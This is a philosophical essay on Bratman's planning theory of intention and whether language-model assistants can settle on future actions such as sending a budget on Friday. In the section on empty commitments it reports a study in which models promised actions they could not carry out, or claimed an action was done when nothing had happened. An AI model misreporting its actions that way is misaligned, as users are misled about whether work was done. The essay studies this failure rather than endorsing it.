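# Bratman's planning theory of intention and whether language models can commit themselves to future action

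## Promising to act later: the question and the terms it needs

The philosopher Michael Bratman set out the planning theory of intention in the 1980s. Its central claim is that a person who intends a future action has settled on that action as part of a plan. Bratman had human beings in mind, but computer scientists soon applied the theory to artificial agents. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a harder case. They produce fluent sentences about what they will do tomorrow or next week, and philosophers disagree about whether those sentences express any intention.

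Suppose a user asks an assistant on Monday to rework a department's budget, and the assistant answers, "I'll send you the revised budget on Friday at nine." If a colleague said this, it would normally mean that she had made up her mind, and the user could stop thinking about the task. What would have to be true on Monday for the assistant to have committed itself in the same way?

Whether the assistant was committed depends on whether, on Monday, it had settled on sending the budget later, not on what happened on Friday. A colleague who made up her mind on Monday to send it but broke her leg on Thursday was still committed, while one who gave the budget no thought until she happened to come across the file on Friday was not, even though she sent it. Philosophers call being settled on a later action a future-directed intention. Here, "commitment" means being settled in this sense, which is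 not yet a duty to anyone.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text. If the added token was "all", the probability of "the" is now 0.77.

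The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. For a starting text *c* and a response of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ:

P(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ | *c*) = P(*t*₁ | *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *c*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

In the textbook's example, the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

The model generates the budget sentence in the same way. After "I'll send you the revised budget on", it might give "Friday" a high probability and "Thursday" a lower one, and the next token is then picked at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature affects how often a token other than the most likely one is picked. The same request can therefore produce a promise on one run and a refusal on the next.

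A model's context is all the text it can take into account when it produces the next token. In an ordinary chat, the context holds the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's latest message and the part of the reply the model has already produced. It can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Many recent models also write out some reasoning before the visible answer, and those reasoning tokens are part of the context too. Generation ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

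A turn is everything a system does between receiving a message and handing control back. A session is one continuous conversation or run that shares a context. Nothing runs between turns. A person who says on Monday that she will send a budget on Friday still exists on Tuesday and Wednesday, and may remember the budget while doing something else. A language model runs on Tuesday only if somebody or something sends it a request that day.

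So it matters what remains of Monday's exchange. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish a model's weights, the lasting numbers that encode what it learned in training, from its activations, its temporary states while it processes a particular text. An ordinary conversation does not change the weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework* describes models as largely static once deployed, and proposes a "sleep" phase that would let them absorb new facts. The activations do not last either. Jurafsky and Martin write that whatever a model picks up from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

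That leaves text as the way to carry Monday's sentence about the budget forward. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the full conversation again with every request. If the user asks on Tuesday whether the budget is on track, the model receives Monday's sentence only because the software has included it again. The guide also says that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves, so these need not have come from Claude. A developer could insert the budget sentence even if no model had ever produced it, and Tuesday's reply would start from the same words. Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation on its own side, but a stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request, too soon to carry the sentence from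 Monday to Friday.

Finding out whether a trained language model plans, or settles on anything, requires evidence about trained models. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot intend anything because it merely predicts words. This inference ignores the further training that developers give a model after the word-prediction stage, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. The way a model produces text shows where to look for evidence: inside a single turn, in the text that passes from one turn to the next, and in whatever software surrounds the model.

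### What the surrounding software adds

That software, the scaffold, consists of ordinary programs that call the model repeatedly and give it tools, files and memory. Jurafsky and Martin define an agent as a language model that can act in the world by calling other programs, and they stress that little changes inside the model. Actions such as searching the web or looking up a calendar are added to what it can generate.

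One well-known design, ReAct, has the model cycle through a line of reasoning, an action and an observation of the result. With the budget, the model might first generate a request to open the spreadsheet. The scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the context. The model then runs again and generates a request to change a figure, and the scaffold makes the change and reports the result. This cycle can repeat within one turn until the model produces a final answer.

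A scaffold can also save text and load it into a later session, and it can start a session at a set time without a message from the user. Both abilities matter for the Friday example. They affect what is in the context and when the model runs, but the model's job stays the same.

"The assistant" can therefore mean the model alone or the whole system, and a claim may be true of one but false of the other. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representing the world are primarily about the model, while questions about dispositions to act are about the chatbot built on it. An intention to send a budget on Friday seems to involve both, since something has to represent sending it and something has to be disposed to do so.

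### Three test cases

Three versions of the assistant, each of which produces the same sentence on Monday, keep these possibilities apart.

In *plain chat* the assistant has no tools and no memory beyond the session. If the user does not write again, nothing happens on Friday at nine. If the user opens a new session that morning, its context contains nothing about the budget.

*Chat with memory* adds notes that the scaffold keeps across sessions. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an article on the legal side of such features, describes a system that remembers its user as one designed to read selected notes. A note that the user expects the budget on Friday could enter the context of a session the user starts on Friday afternoon, but it cannot start a session at nine.

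The *scheduled agent* has stored plans, memory and a scheduler that starts the system. For the budget example, it also needs a tool that can send the file. Products roughly like this are on the market. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains how users can set up one-time or recurring tasks in a conversation. Exact delivery times require an eligible paid plan, and if sending a message needs the user's approval, the task pauses until the user gives it. Anthropic offers scheduled tasks that run in the cloud from a saved prompt. Each run opens a new session, and a run set for exactly nine can start several minutes late. Because the task runs autonomously, the company tells users to make the prompt self-contained. The Friday run is therefore a new computation on text that a person or a model stored earlier in the week.

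The three cases differ in whether the Monday sentence could come true. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if it concerns an action after the current turn and nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry that action out. In plain chat, the budget promise is empty because the assistant cannot send files and will not be running at nine. Adding memory alone fixes neither problem. A scheduler and a sending tool make the promise feasible, but the agent must also call the right tool in the same turn, which the paper calls anchoring. A scheduled agent that produces the sentence without setting the timer is no more able to keep the promise on Friday than plain chat is.

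Tang and colleagues also measured how often models go wrong here. They put 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent or a summary to be sent the next morning, to four small open-weight models (8 to 14 billion parameters). With no tools and no information about their runtime, the models failed in 45.9% of responses. Most failures were empty promises, and the rest reported an action as done when nothing had happened. The automatic checker behind these figures tends to flag too much, but even if every alarm that human annotators disputed was false, the rate would be at least 31.5%. Giving the models a short paragraph of facts about their situation, for instance that they run only when the user sends a message, brought the failures down to 25.0%. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of responses without any such paragraph, mostly because it told users what it could not do.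 (It also served as the judge of its own replies.)

The Monday sentence is therefore weak evidence that anything has been arranged when it comes from a small model, and better evidence when it comes from a frontier model. But feasibility and anchoring are facts about tools and timers, and they don't amount to an intention. A kitchen timer set on Monday can ring on Friday without having settled on anything. A person can also intend something that isn't feasible, as when she sincerely intends to send a file without knowing that somebody deleted it an hour ago.

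### Predicting, wanting, intending and promising

"I'll send you the revised budget on Friday at nine" can express several different things, and the argument about language models depends on distinguishing them. An accountant working on that budget can illustrate each one.

She may *predict* that she will act. She remarks on Monday that she will be up late on Thursday fixing formulas again. She bases this on how the past few months have gone, and she may be doing her best to prevent it.

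She may *want* to act. She would love to spend Friday morning at the beach, but she hasn't decided to go, and she could want this all week without doing anything to get there.

The accountant may *intend* to act. On Monday she decides to finish the budget before Friday's meeting, keeps Thursday afternoon free for it and tells nobody. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) distinguishes intending from wanting with the example of exercise, which people often intend to do without wanting to at all. The primer defines intention as "choice with commitment", a phrase from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, and follows Bratman's account of what intentions do. If she drops her plan on Wednesday for no reason, she may be foolish, but she has wronged no one.

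A person may *promise* to act. If she tells a client that he will have the budget on Friday at nine, and he accepts, he is entitled to it. He can complain if it does not come, and he can release her from the promise. Her duty to him is called a promissory obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises notes how odd it is that a speaker seems to create a duty just by speaking. David Hume thought it among the "most mysterious and incomprehensible operations" imaginable and compared it to transubstantiation.

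The paper on empty promises uses "commitment" for something close to this last relation. Following earlier work on communication between software agents, Tang and colleagues write a commitment as ⟨*x*, *y*, *φ*, *α*, *ρ*, *δ*⟩, in which a debtor *x* owes a creditor *y* the action *α* once the condition *φ* holds, within the time window *δ*, unless *ρ* releases the debtor. In the budget example, *x* is the assistant, *y* is the user, *α* is the sending and *φ* is the arrival of Friday at nine. The formula describes what one party owes another and does not mention the debtor's state of mind, whereas commitment in Bratman's sense is a state of one agent, whether or not anyone else has a stake in it.

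Listeners tend not to distinguish these things. In *From predictions to promises*, the linguist Kissine asks why people by default hear a statement about the speaker's own future action as a commitment. He looks for the explanation in the structure of rational intentions, the conditions under which predictions are in order, and the evolutionary advantages of cooperation, because he argues that the meaning of the word "will" cannot provide it. If he is right, a user will naturally take the Monday sentence as a commitment, but this reflects how people interpret such sentences and doesn't show what, if anything, the assistant has settled.

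The fact that a language model predicts tokens does not by itself make the budget sentence a prediction that the assistant will act. The probability that a model assigns to "Friday" concerns which token comes next, and has no direct bearing on how likely the budget is to arrive. In plain chat, a model could give "Friday" a probability of 0.99 even though there is no chance of a budget arriving unprompted on Friday at nine. Millière and Buckner report a related argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who hold that no one has a sound way to get from the probability of a token to a degree of belief in a proposition.

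### The argument to be tested

Promising requires the capacity for future-directed intention. Language models lack that capacity. Therefore language models cannot promise.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise about promising is only that promising requires the capacity to intend. People sometimes promise with no intention of performing, but this does not refute the premise, because they could have intended to keep their word. "Whether promising requires the capacity to intend" tests this premise against the main theories of promising.

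Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions at all. According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that anyone who grants that a model answers questions must also grant it the beliefs and intentions that make answering a coherent act. Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that models represent the world, but think the evidence about their dispositions to act is inconclusive. Neither position settles whether a model can intend on Monday to do something on Friday. "Bratman's account of intentions as parts of plans" and "Stability: when an intention may be reconsidered" describe what such an intention would have to be. The next two sections examine whether models have such intentions within a single response and then from one turn to the next. "Agents with stored plans, memory and schedulers" covers what those additions change, and "How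 well language-model agents keep to their plans" covers the agents' measured behaviour.

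## Bratman's account of intentions as parts of plans

In 1963 Donald Davidson gave a simple account of acting with an intention. On this account, a woman flicks a switch with the intention of lighting the room if she flicks it because she wants the room lit and believes that flicking the switch will light it. She needs no further state of mind called an intention. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, calls this a "glue theory" because it treats intention as nothing more than the relation between an action, a desire and a belief.

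The account has trouble explaining intentions about future action. On Monday an accountant decides to send a client the revised budget on Friday at nine. She hasn't opened the spreadsheet, so there is no action yet for a desire and a belief to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates the problem with someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book. By 1978 Davidson had recognized the problem himself and accepted that such "pure intending" is a state in its own right. He saw no reason to deny that the same state is present when the person acts.

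One could still try to reduce that state to desires and beliefs. Perhaps the accountant's intention to send the budget consists of wanting to send it more than she wants to do anything else she could do on Friday at nine, and believing that she will send it. Robert Audi defended a reduction of this kind in 1973.

Bratman (1984) rejects all such reductions in *Two Faces of Intention*. He writes that people are "planning creatures". They often settle on plans in advance, sometimes choosing one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs support equally. Suppose the accountant and her client would be just as happy with ten o'clock as with nine. She picks nine and then arranges her Friday around it. Something about her has changed, though she wants neither hour more than before. A defender of the reduction can reply that she now believes she will send the budget at nine. But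 she seems to believe this because she has settled on nine, so the belief would be a result of the state that needs explaining.

A person can also have conflicting desires without being irrational, which is not true of intentions. Bratman can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both.

In the 1984 paper, Bratman argues against the reduction in a way he calls indirect, by showing how much a theory can explain once it treats intentions as states of their own kind. He does not claim to refute the reduction. He developed the theory at length in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, most philosophers of action have given up the reduction, although it remains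 fairly common in ethics and the philosophy of mind. Cognitive science seems to support Bratman's view. Carruthers argues in *The Will* that the field relies on an irreducible notion of intention, which neuroscientists often study under the name "prospective memory".

### Why anyone plans ahead

A mind with unlimited time could leave every decision to the last moment, then compare all its options and pick the best. Bratman gives two reasons why people don't do this.

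One reason to decide in advance is that thinking takes time, and there is often little of it when the moment to act arrives. If the accountant decides on Monday, when the office is quiet, she can use that thinking to guide what she does on a hectic Friday. Another reason is coordination. The budget needs travel figures from the sales team, a day of work, and a client who is at his desk to read it. These are unlikely to come together unless she and the others can count on what she is going to do. Bratman describes the ability to settle on coordinating plans as a kind of universal means, because it helps with goals of almost every sort.

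Such plans are usually partial, meaning that they fix some ends and leave means and details for later. On Monday the accountant has decided to send the client the budget on Friday at nine, but has not decided whom to ask for the travel figures or whether to attach the file or share a link. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, explain that this is sensible because people cannot foresee how the world will change, so much of the detail in a plan for the distant future is wasted effort. If the sales team moves to a new reporting system on Tuesday, the accountant has to discard an hour-by-hour schedule written on Monday.

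"Plan" has two easily confused meanings. It can mean an abstract sequence of steps, such as a recipe for revising a budget, and the accountant may know several such recipes without intending to follow any of them. In Bratman's theory, having a plan is a state of mind, and a person has a plan only when she has adopted one. The 1988 paper stores known recipes in a "plan library", separate from the agent's intentions.

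### The two sides of commitment

An intention to act later affects a person both when the time comes and before it. When the time comes, the intention controls what she does. The accountant notices on Friday that it is nine o'clock and sends the file, or at least tries to, without reconsidering whether it is a good idea. A mere desire, such as her wish to be at the beach, would be only one consideration among others. Bratman acknowledges that intentions control action only normally, not always. A person who loses track of the time can fail to act on an intention she never gave up.

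Her commitment also affects her thinking between Monday and Friday. Because of her plan, she now has to work out how to get the travel figures by Wednesday evening. She could ask the sales manager on Tuesday, ask his assistant on Wednesday morning, or go through the expense claims herself on Wednesday afternoon. But she already plans to be at her daughter's concert on Wednesday afternoon, so she drops the third option without weighing it. She then weighs asking the manager, who is slow, against asking the assistant, who makes mistakes.

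Bratman says that plans pose problems for deliberation and provide a "filter of admissibility" for options. Her plan for Friday makes certain options relevant because they are ways of getting the figures, and her plan for the concert makes one of them inadmissible. When she compares the manager with the assistant, neither plan counts in favor of either one. Bratman says that intentions supply "framework reasons", which shape what a person deliberates about, while desires and beliefs supply the considerations the person weighs within that frame.

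The filter applies to unexpected opportunities too. On Tuesday a colleague invites the accountant to a workshop that takes up the whole of Thursday, the only day she has left for the revision. Bratman and colleagues built this kind of case into their design for an artificial agent. One component proposes means to ends that the agent already has, and another proposes options when something changes in the environment. Every proposal then goes through a compatibility filter, which checks it against the agent's existing plans, and only the survivors reach the stage where the agent weighs options against each other. The invitation would normally go no further than the filter. (The design includes an override for offers that are too important to ignore. When an agent should reopen a plan is the subject of the next section.)

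This saves effort only if filtering takes much less effort than deliberating. The 1988 paper suggests, for example, that a filter could reject any option that overlaps in time with something the agent already intends. A simple filter makes errors. It is "leaky" if it lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and "clogged" if it blocks some that don't. A filter that compared only times would miss a conflict over money, such as one between a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch and the option of paying cash for a book afterward.

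The accountant can also base further plans on her existing plan. She can assume that the client will have the budget by half past nine on Friday, and arrange to discuss it with him at ten.

These effects on reasoning distinguish what a person intends from what she merely expects to bring about. Bratman's example is a runner who intends to run a marathon and knows that it will wear down his sneakers. He doesn't look for ways to wear them down or check during the race whether they are wearing down. He does look for a way to get to the track by nine, because he intends to be there, even if only as a means to running. The accountant may likewise know that her revised budget will annoy the sales manager because it cuts his travel money, but her plan hasn't failed if he doesn't mind.

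### Consistency and means-end coherence

Plans must meet two requirements to serve this purpose, and Bratman considers it irrational, other things being equal, to violate either one.

Let *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ be everything a person intends and let *B* be everything she believes. Bratman's consistency requirement is that she can carry out *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ together, given *B*.

- Her intentions are *weakly consistent* if it is possible for *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ all to happen.
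- They are *strongly consistent* if it is possible for *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ all to happen while everything in *B* is true.

Bratman requires intentions to be strongly consistent, and "consistency" means strong consistency from here on. Suppose the accountant intends to send the revised budget on Friday at nine and also accepts the invitation to Thursday's workshop. She could in principle do both, so the two intentions are weakly consistent. But she believes that the revision takes a full day and that Thursday is the only day she has. If her beliefs are true, she cannot do both, so her intentions violate Bratman's requirement.

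The requirement covers the whole set of intentions at once, so checking them in pairs isn't enough. Any two of three two-hour jobs fit into a four-hour afternoon, but all three don't. A conditional intention counts as carried out if its condition never comes about. The accountant may intend to phone the client if he sends no corrections by Thursday. If he does send them by then, she has carried out that intention without phoning him.

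Having many intentions at once creates a problem for the definition. If the accountant has twenty unrelated intentions for the month and thinks each is 95% likely to succeed, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so she should expect at least one to fail. Her intentions are then inconsistent with her reasonable belief that she won't manage everything, yet she seems rational. Sam Shpall has discussed this as "the calendar paradox", and Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, allows for exceptions of this kind. Consistency is therefore better understood as a strong default than as a rule without exceptions.

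Means-end coherence is the requirement to intend, in time, the means one believes necessary to an intended end. A person breaks it when all of the following are true of her:

- she intends an end *E*;
- she believes that *E* requires a means *M*;
- she believes that *M* will happen only if she settles on it now;
- she does not intend *M*.

The third condition allows plans to be partial. On Monday the accountant has no idea how she will get the travel figures, and she doesn't need to know yet. But she is incoherent if, on Wednesday morning, she believes that this is her last chance to ask for them, still intends to send the budget, and has not settled on asking anyone. She can fix this by settling on asking the assistant or by giving up her plan to send the budget on Friday. The requirement doesn't determine which she should do, or whether she should ask the manager or the assistant when either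 could help. If she still intends to send the budget, she only needs to have settled on some way of getting the figures.

Bratman does not require people to intend means that they can carry out by skill, without planning them. A skilled basketball player who intends to take a jump shot may know that he has to stop on his left foot. He need not intend to stop on that foot, because people plan at a level of detail that suits their skills, and he has trained enough to do it without planning. Similarly, the accountant can intend to write an email without intending each keystroke.

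### The video games: trying without intending

Bratman rejects what he calls the Simple View, which holds that a person intends to do whatever she does intentionally. He argues from the fact that the requirement of consistency applies to what people intend but not to everything they try to do.

The argument develops through three versions of a video game. In the first, a skilled player guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target because of his skill, so he clearly hits it intentionally. The Simple View implies that he also intended to hit it, which raises no problem in this version.

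In the second version he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He hits target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intends to hit it. But he tries just as hard, and with just as much skill, to hit target 2, so if he intends to hit either target, he intends to hit both. This is not yet a problem for the Simple View, because as far as he knows, he could hit both.

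In the third version, the two games are linked, and the player knows it. If he is about to hit both targets at the same moment, the machines shut down, and he can hit either target but never both. Hitting either one earns a reward, and each is difficult to hit, so he tries for both to raise his chances. He hits target 1 in the way he was trying to, and again he hits it intentionally. On the Simple View, he must have intended to hit target 1 and, by symmetry, target 2. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he couldn't carry out together, which is irrational. But his strategy was rational, so the Simple View is false.

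Bratman considers several defenses of the Simple View. One is that consistency applies only to intentions about the future, and the player's intentions concern the present. But the player may have planned the games that morning as part of his day, and it would be odd if the requirement lapsed when he sat down to play. Beliefs about the present aren't exempt from consistency either. Another defense is that the reward gives the player a good reason to have inconsistent intentions. Bratman replies that the reward gives him a reason to *try* for each target, which he can do without intending to hit each one.

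A third defence is that the only thing the player did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. That would be right if the player fired a single shot at two targets standing close together. In Bratman's case, though, the player watches each target separately and adjusts each missile to its own target, and he stops trying for target 1 because he sees that he has hit it.

Bratman allows several accounts of what the player intended. The player may have intended to try for each target, for instance, or to hit target 1 if he could and likewise target 2. On any of these accounts, he could hit target 1 intentionally while carrying out his intention. Bratman says that hitting target 1 lay within the "motivational potential" of the intention, but he admits that this phrase marks a gap for a fuller theory to fill.

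The weak point of the argument is that it separates trying from intending. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose 1957 book *Intention* shaped the modern debate, wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and one might think this holds even more clearly for intending. Bratman replies that an intention also constrains a person's other plans. Intending to hit target 1 would rule out, for the player, any plan to hit target 2, but trying to hit target 1 does not. This reply works for anyone who accepts that intentions are the states that fit together into plans. A philosopher who defines intention by what guides a person's behaviour at the moment has less reason to accept it.

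If Bratman is right, skilled pursuit of a goal is not enough to show that a person intends to reach it. The evidence must also include which options she rules out because of the goal and how she works out the steps to reach it.

### Why the requirements bind

Most people would agree that it is a mistake to intend to be in two places at once, but philosophers disagree about why.

Bratman's original answer was practical. People have intentions about the future largely because such intentions help them coordinate, and inconsistent or incoherent plans are bad at this. But the general usefulness of consistent, coherent plans does not show that the accountant is irrational on an occasion when her muddled plans would do no harm. J. J. C. Smart similarly criticized people who stick to a useful rule even when breaking it would be better, calling this "rule-worship".

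Cognitivists explain the rational requirements on intention by appeal to those on belief. Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman both held that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. This would explain why "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go" sounds odd. It would also mean that a person with inconsistent intentions has inconsistent beliefs, so the requirement that intentions be consistent needs no separate explanation. Means-end coherence seems to follow as well. If an accountant intends to send the budget, and so believes that she will, and also believes that she will send it only if she asks for the figures, then she ought to believe that she will ask for them.

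Bratman doubts that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. He might intend to stop at a bookstore on his way home while knowing that, once on his bike, he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and forget. He then believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, but he still plans to stop.

A cognitivist could weaken the requirement and say that intending involves believing only that one will *probably* succeed. But then a person could rationally intend each of two actions and not both together, which is a problem because intentions are supposed to combine into larger plans. Suppose the accountant thinks that she is 70% likely to send the budget on Friday and 70% likely to file a tax return that day, and that the two are independent. The chance that she does both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so she cannot rationally believe that she will probably do both.

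In "Intention, Belief, and Instrumental Rationality" (2009), Bratman adds that people can be wrong about their own intentions. Suppose the accountant believes on Wednesday that she has decided to ask the assistant for the figures, when she has only considered it. Her beliefs fit together: she believes that she will send the budget, that this requires asking, and that she will ask. But she does not intend to ask, so she is means-end incoherent. A cognitivist can correctly point out that she has a false belief about herself, but that is a different fault from an incoherent plan, and only the incoherent plan explains what has gone wrong with her preparations for Friday. Like the bookstore case, this one shows a gap between a person's beliefs and her plans.

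In later work, Bratman (2017) still thinks there are practical reasons to be a planner, but argues that these reasons alone don't explain the force of the requirements in each particular case. He adds that the requirements track what it takes for a planning agent to govern her own life, both at a given time and over time. If the accountant intends to spend Thursday on the budget and also intends to spend it at the workshop, there is no answer to where she stands on how to spend Thursday, so she has no standpoint from which to direct herself.

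Bratman argues that an agent who already has the capacities for planning and for self-governance over time is under rational pressure to make such self-governance one of her ends. He needs this argument because somebody might not care about governing her own life, and he can't just reply that doing so is valuable. He accepts that a thing's value does not by itself put a person under rational pressure to pursue it, because there are too many good things and too little time. Much of his later view depends on the claim that these agents are under such pressure, and a sceptic will want to know where the pressure comes from.

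The sceptics deny that the requirements have any authority of their own. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) starts from a would-be murderer, who cannot give himself a reason to buy poison just by making it his goal to kill someone. Raz holds that a reason to take the means comes from the value of the action it makes possible, whether or not anyone has adopted that action as an end. A mother who cares only about her career still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old, because she has a reason to feed the child. Likewise, the accountant has a reason to ask for the travel figures if the budget is worth sending, and her decision to send it adds no further reason.

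Raz grants that people's ends affect what it is rational for them to do, and that a murderer who bungles the means to his end is irrational in the same way as someone with worthy ends who does the same. But he denies that this takes a special kind of rationality. Wallace (2005) explains in *Comment on Raz* that Raz counts the dispositions and patterns of thought that generally help people achieve what they set out to do as virtues of agency.

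Niko Kolodny has broader worries about coherence, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes Raz's objections as special cases of them. Kolodny suspects that a concern for coherence as such is a concern for "psychic tidiness", and asks why anyone should care about that. On this approach, a person with conflicting intentions has usually made a more ordinary mistake, which is to intend something her reasons don't support. The accountant shouldn't intend to go to the workshop, because the budget matters more, and the conflict between her intentions is a symptom of that mistake.

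Raz and Bratman disagree less than they seem to, since Bratman also denies that intentions are ordinary reasons. They disagree about whether the accountant with clashing plans has made a further mistake beyond her mistakes about what is worth doing. The hardest case for those who deny this further mistake is one where the options are equally good. If the workshop and the budget are equally worthwhile, her reasons allow her to intend either, yet if she intends both, she has plans she cannot carry out together. Kolodny can answer that once she is going to do one of them, she has no reason to aim at the other as well. Both sides accept that human planners mostly keep their intentions consistent and coherent, and that they get more done as a result.

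### Spontaneous action and intending as being under way

David Velleman objected that a theory built around planning does not fit spontaneous action. Bratman had raised a version of this worry in a footnote to the 1984 paper. If someone unexpectedly throws you a ball and you reach up and catch it, you catch it intentionally, whereas blinking at it would be a reflex. But you had no plan to catch it, and it isn't obvious that you were in any state like the accountant's on Monday.

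Bratman mentions two possible replies to this objection without choosing between them. Perhaps you have a general intention to protect yourself from flying objects, and the catch carries it out. Or perhaps the theory covers only the central cases of intentional action, and some intentional acts involve no intention. The second reply seems more honest, but it means Bratman hasn't fully explained what intending to act and acting intentionally have in common, which he set out to do. The objection is less of a problem for his account of future-directed intention, the kind a sentence about Friday would express. It also implies that a creature could be good at catching balls without being able to settle on anything in advance.

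Anscombe's followers start from intentional action, as she did, and reject Bratman's approach of starting from intentions about the future and working towards action. Michael Thompson, who develops her approach, denies that intending is a state of mind. He holds that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, even if they have barely begun. English usage gives this view some support, since on Monday the accountant can say "I'm sending the budget on Friday", using the same verb form she would use while pressing the button.

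The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two main arguments for the view that intending to do something is being on the way to doing it. First, people intend *to do* things, such as go home, and this is hard to restate as an attitude towards a proposition, as one would expect if the view is right. Second, the view explains why "she is asking for the figures because she is sending the budget" and "she is asking for the figures because she intends to send the budget" seem to give the same explanation. The view also accounts for commitment, since a person who decides to do something has thereby embarked on it.

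But buying flour and eggs is different from starting to bake. A person can also intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow without needing to do anything about it until then. Thompson can answer that an action may be under way in so slight a sense that nobody would normally mention it, though the slighter the sense, the harder it is to tell apart from a state of mind. Mistakes are a more serious problem for Thompson. Someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route and has taken a wrong turn can no longer do what she intends, so it is hard to see how she could be on the way to doing it. Intentions can also have a complicated logical form. People can intend *not* to be hit by a car, or to have a drink or a dessert but not both, without being in the middle of any particular action. Bratman's theory handles these easily, because an intention not to do something can rule out options just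 as any other intention can.

On a day between Monday and Friday, such as Wednesday, a follower of Thompson would ask whether sending the budget is in progress, however faintly, while Bratman would ask whether the accountant is in a state that would make her turn down a conflicting invitation.

### What kind of thing can have an intention

Bratman explains intention by its functional role, which consists of what normally causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what it leads to. An intention typically comes from deliberation. It then prompts reasoning about how to carry it out, rules out conflicting options, and controls conduct when the time comes. Bratman describes this role without mentioning neurons or consciousness, so on his description alone, anything with states that play the role would have intentions.

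Bratman's 1988 paper is about agents "whether humans or robots", and its argument for planning is based on the fact that neither can do unlimited computation in a fixed time. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque turned the roles Bratman gives to intentions into a formal theory, which they offered both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action.

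This openness has limits, because the roles connect intentions to other states, and a thing can have intentions only if it has those states. For example, an agent's plans must be consistent with its beliefs as well as with each other. If a system has no beliefs about its Thursday, its plan to send a budget on Friday can be inconsistent only with its other plans. Philosophers who deny that a machine can have beliefs or desires will therefore deny that it has intentions in Bratman's sense, and his theory gives them no reason to change their minds.

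Many theories treat an intention as an executive state, one that represents an action and tends to cause it. In *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions*, Lumer argues that an intention must also bring together the agent's desires, feelings and thoughts about the action, and so represent what she prefers to happen.

It is also unclear how far the requirements are part of the role. Bratman describes intention through "a network of regularities and norms". A review of his 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reads him as holding that the requirements are part of what plans are, so that a person who dismisses them shows incompetence at practical reasoning. On a thin reading, a system has intentions if its states regularly conform to the requirements. On a thicker reading, the system must be guided by the requirements, so that it treats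 a clash between its plans as something to fix. The accountant does this when she notices that she has double-booked Thursday and feels she has to sort it out.

Simple devices can do some of what intentions do. Calendar software that refuses double bookings filters options, and an alarm controls what happens at nine. Neither works out how to get the travel figures. Bratman describes what intentions normally do, but he doesn't say how much of this a state must do to count as an intention.

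## Stability: when an intention may be reconsidered

The accountant decided on Monday to send her client the revised budget on Friday at nine. If she reconsidered the decision every hour, it would save her no thinking, and nobody could arrange anything around it. But she made it with Monday's information, so she can't treat it as irrevocable either. According to the review of Bratman's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up. Stability is an intention's resistance to being reconsidered or dropped, and the difficulty is explaining when that resistance is reasonable.

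To reconsider an intention is to reopen the question of whether to do what one intends. Suppose the accountant hears on Wednesday that the client will be on a train on Friday morning. She may keep working out of habit, without asking whether the news matters. She may ask whether it is worth thinking about and decide that it isn't. Or she may reopen the question, compare Friday at nine with Thursday evening, and settle on Friday at nine again. She reconsiders her intention only in the third case.

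Suppose someone plans to send a client a budget at nine on Friday. The client receives it on time whether she keeps to her plan or reopens the question on Wednesday and reaches the same decision, so he can't tell the difference. But if she reopened the question, the delivery depended on what she decided on Wednesday, and she might have decided otherwise if circumstances had been slightly different that day. An agent that worked everything out afresh each day could therefore look steady for as long as it kept reaching the same answer.

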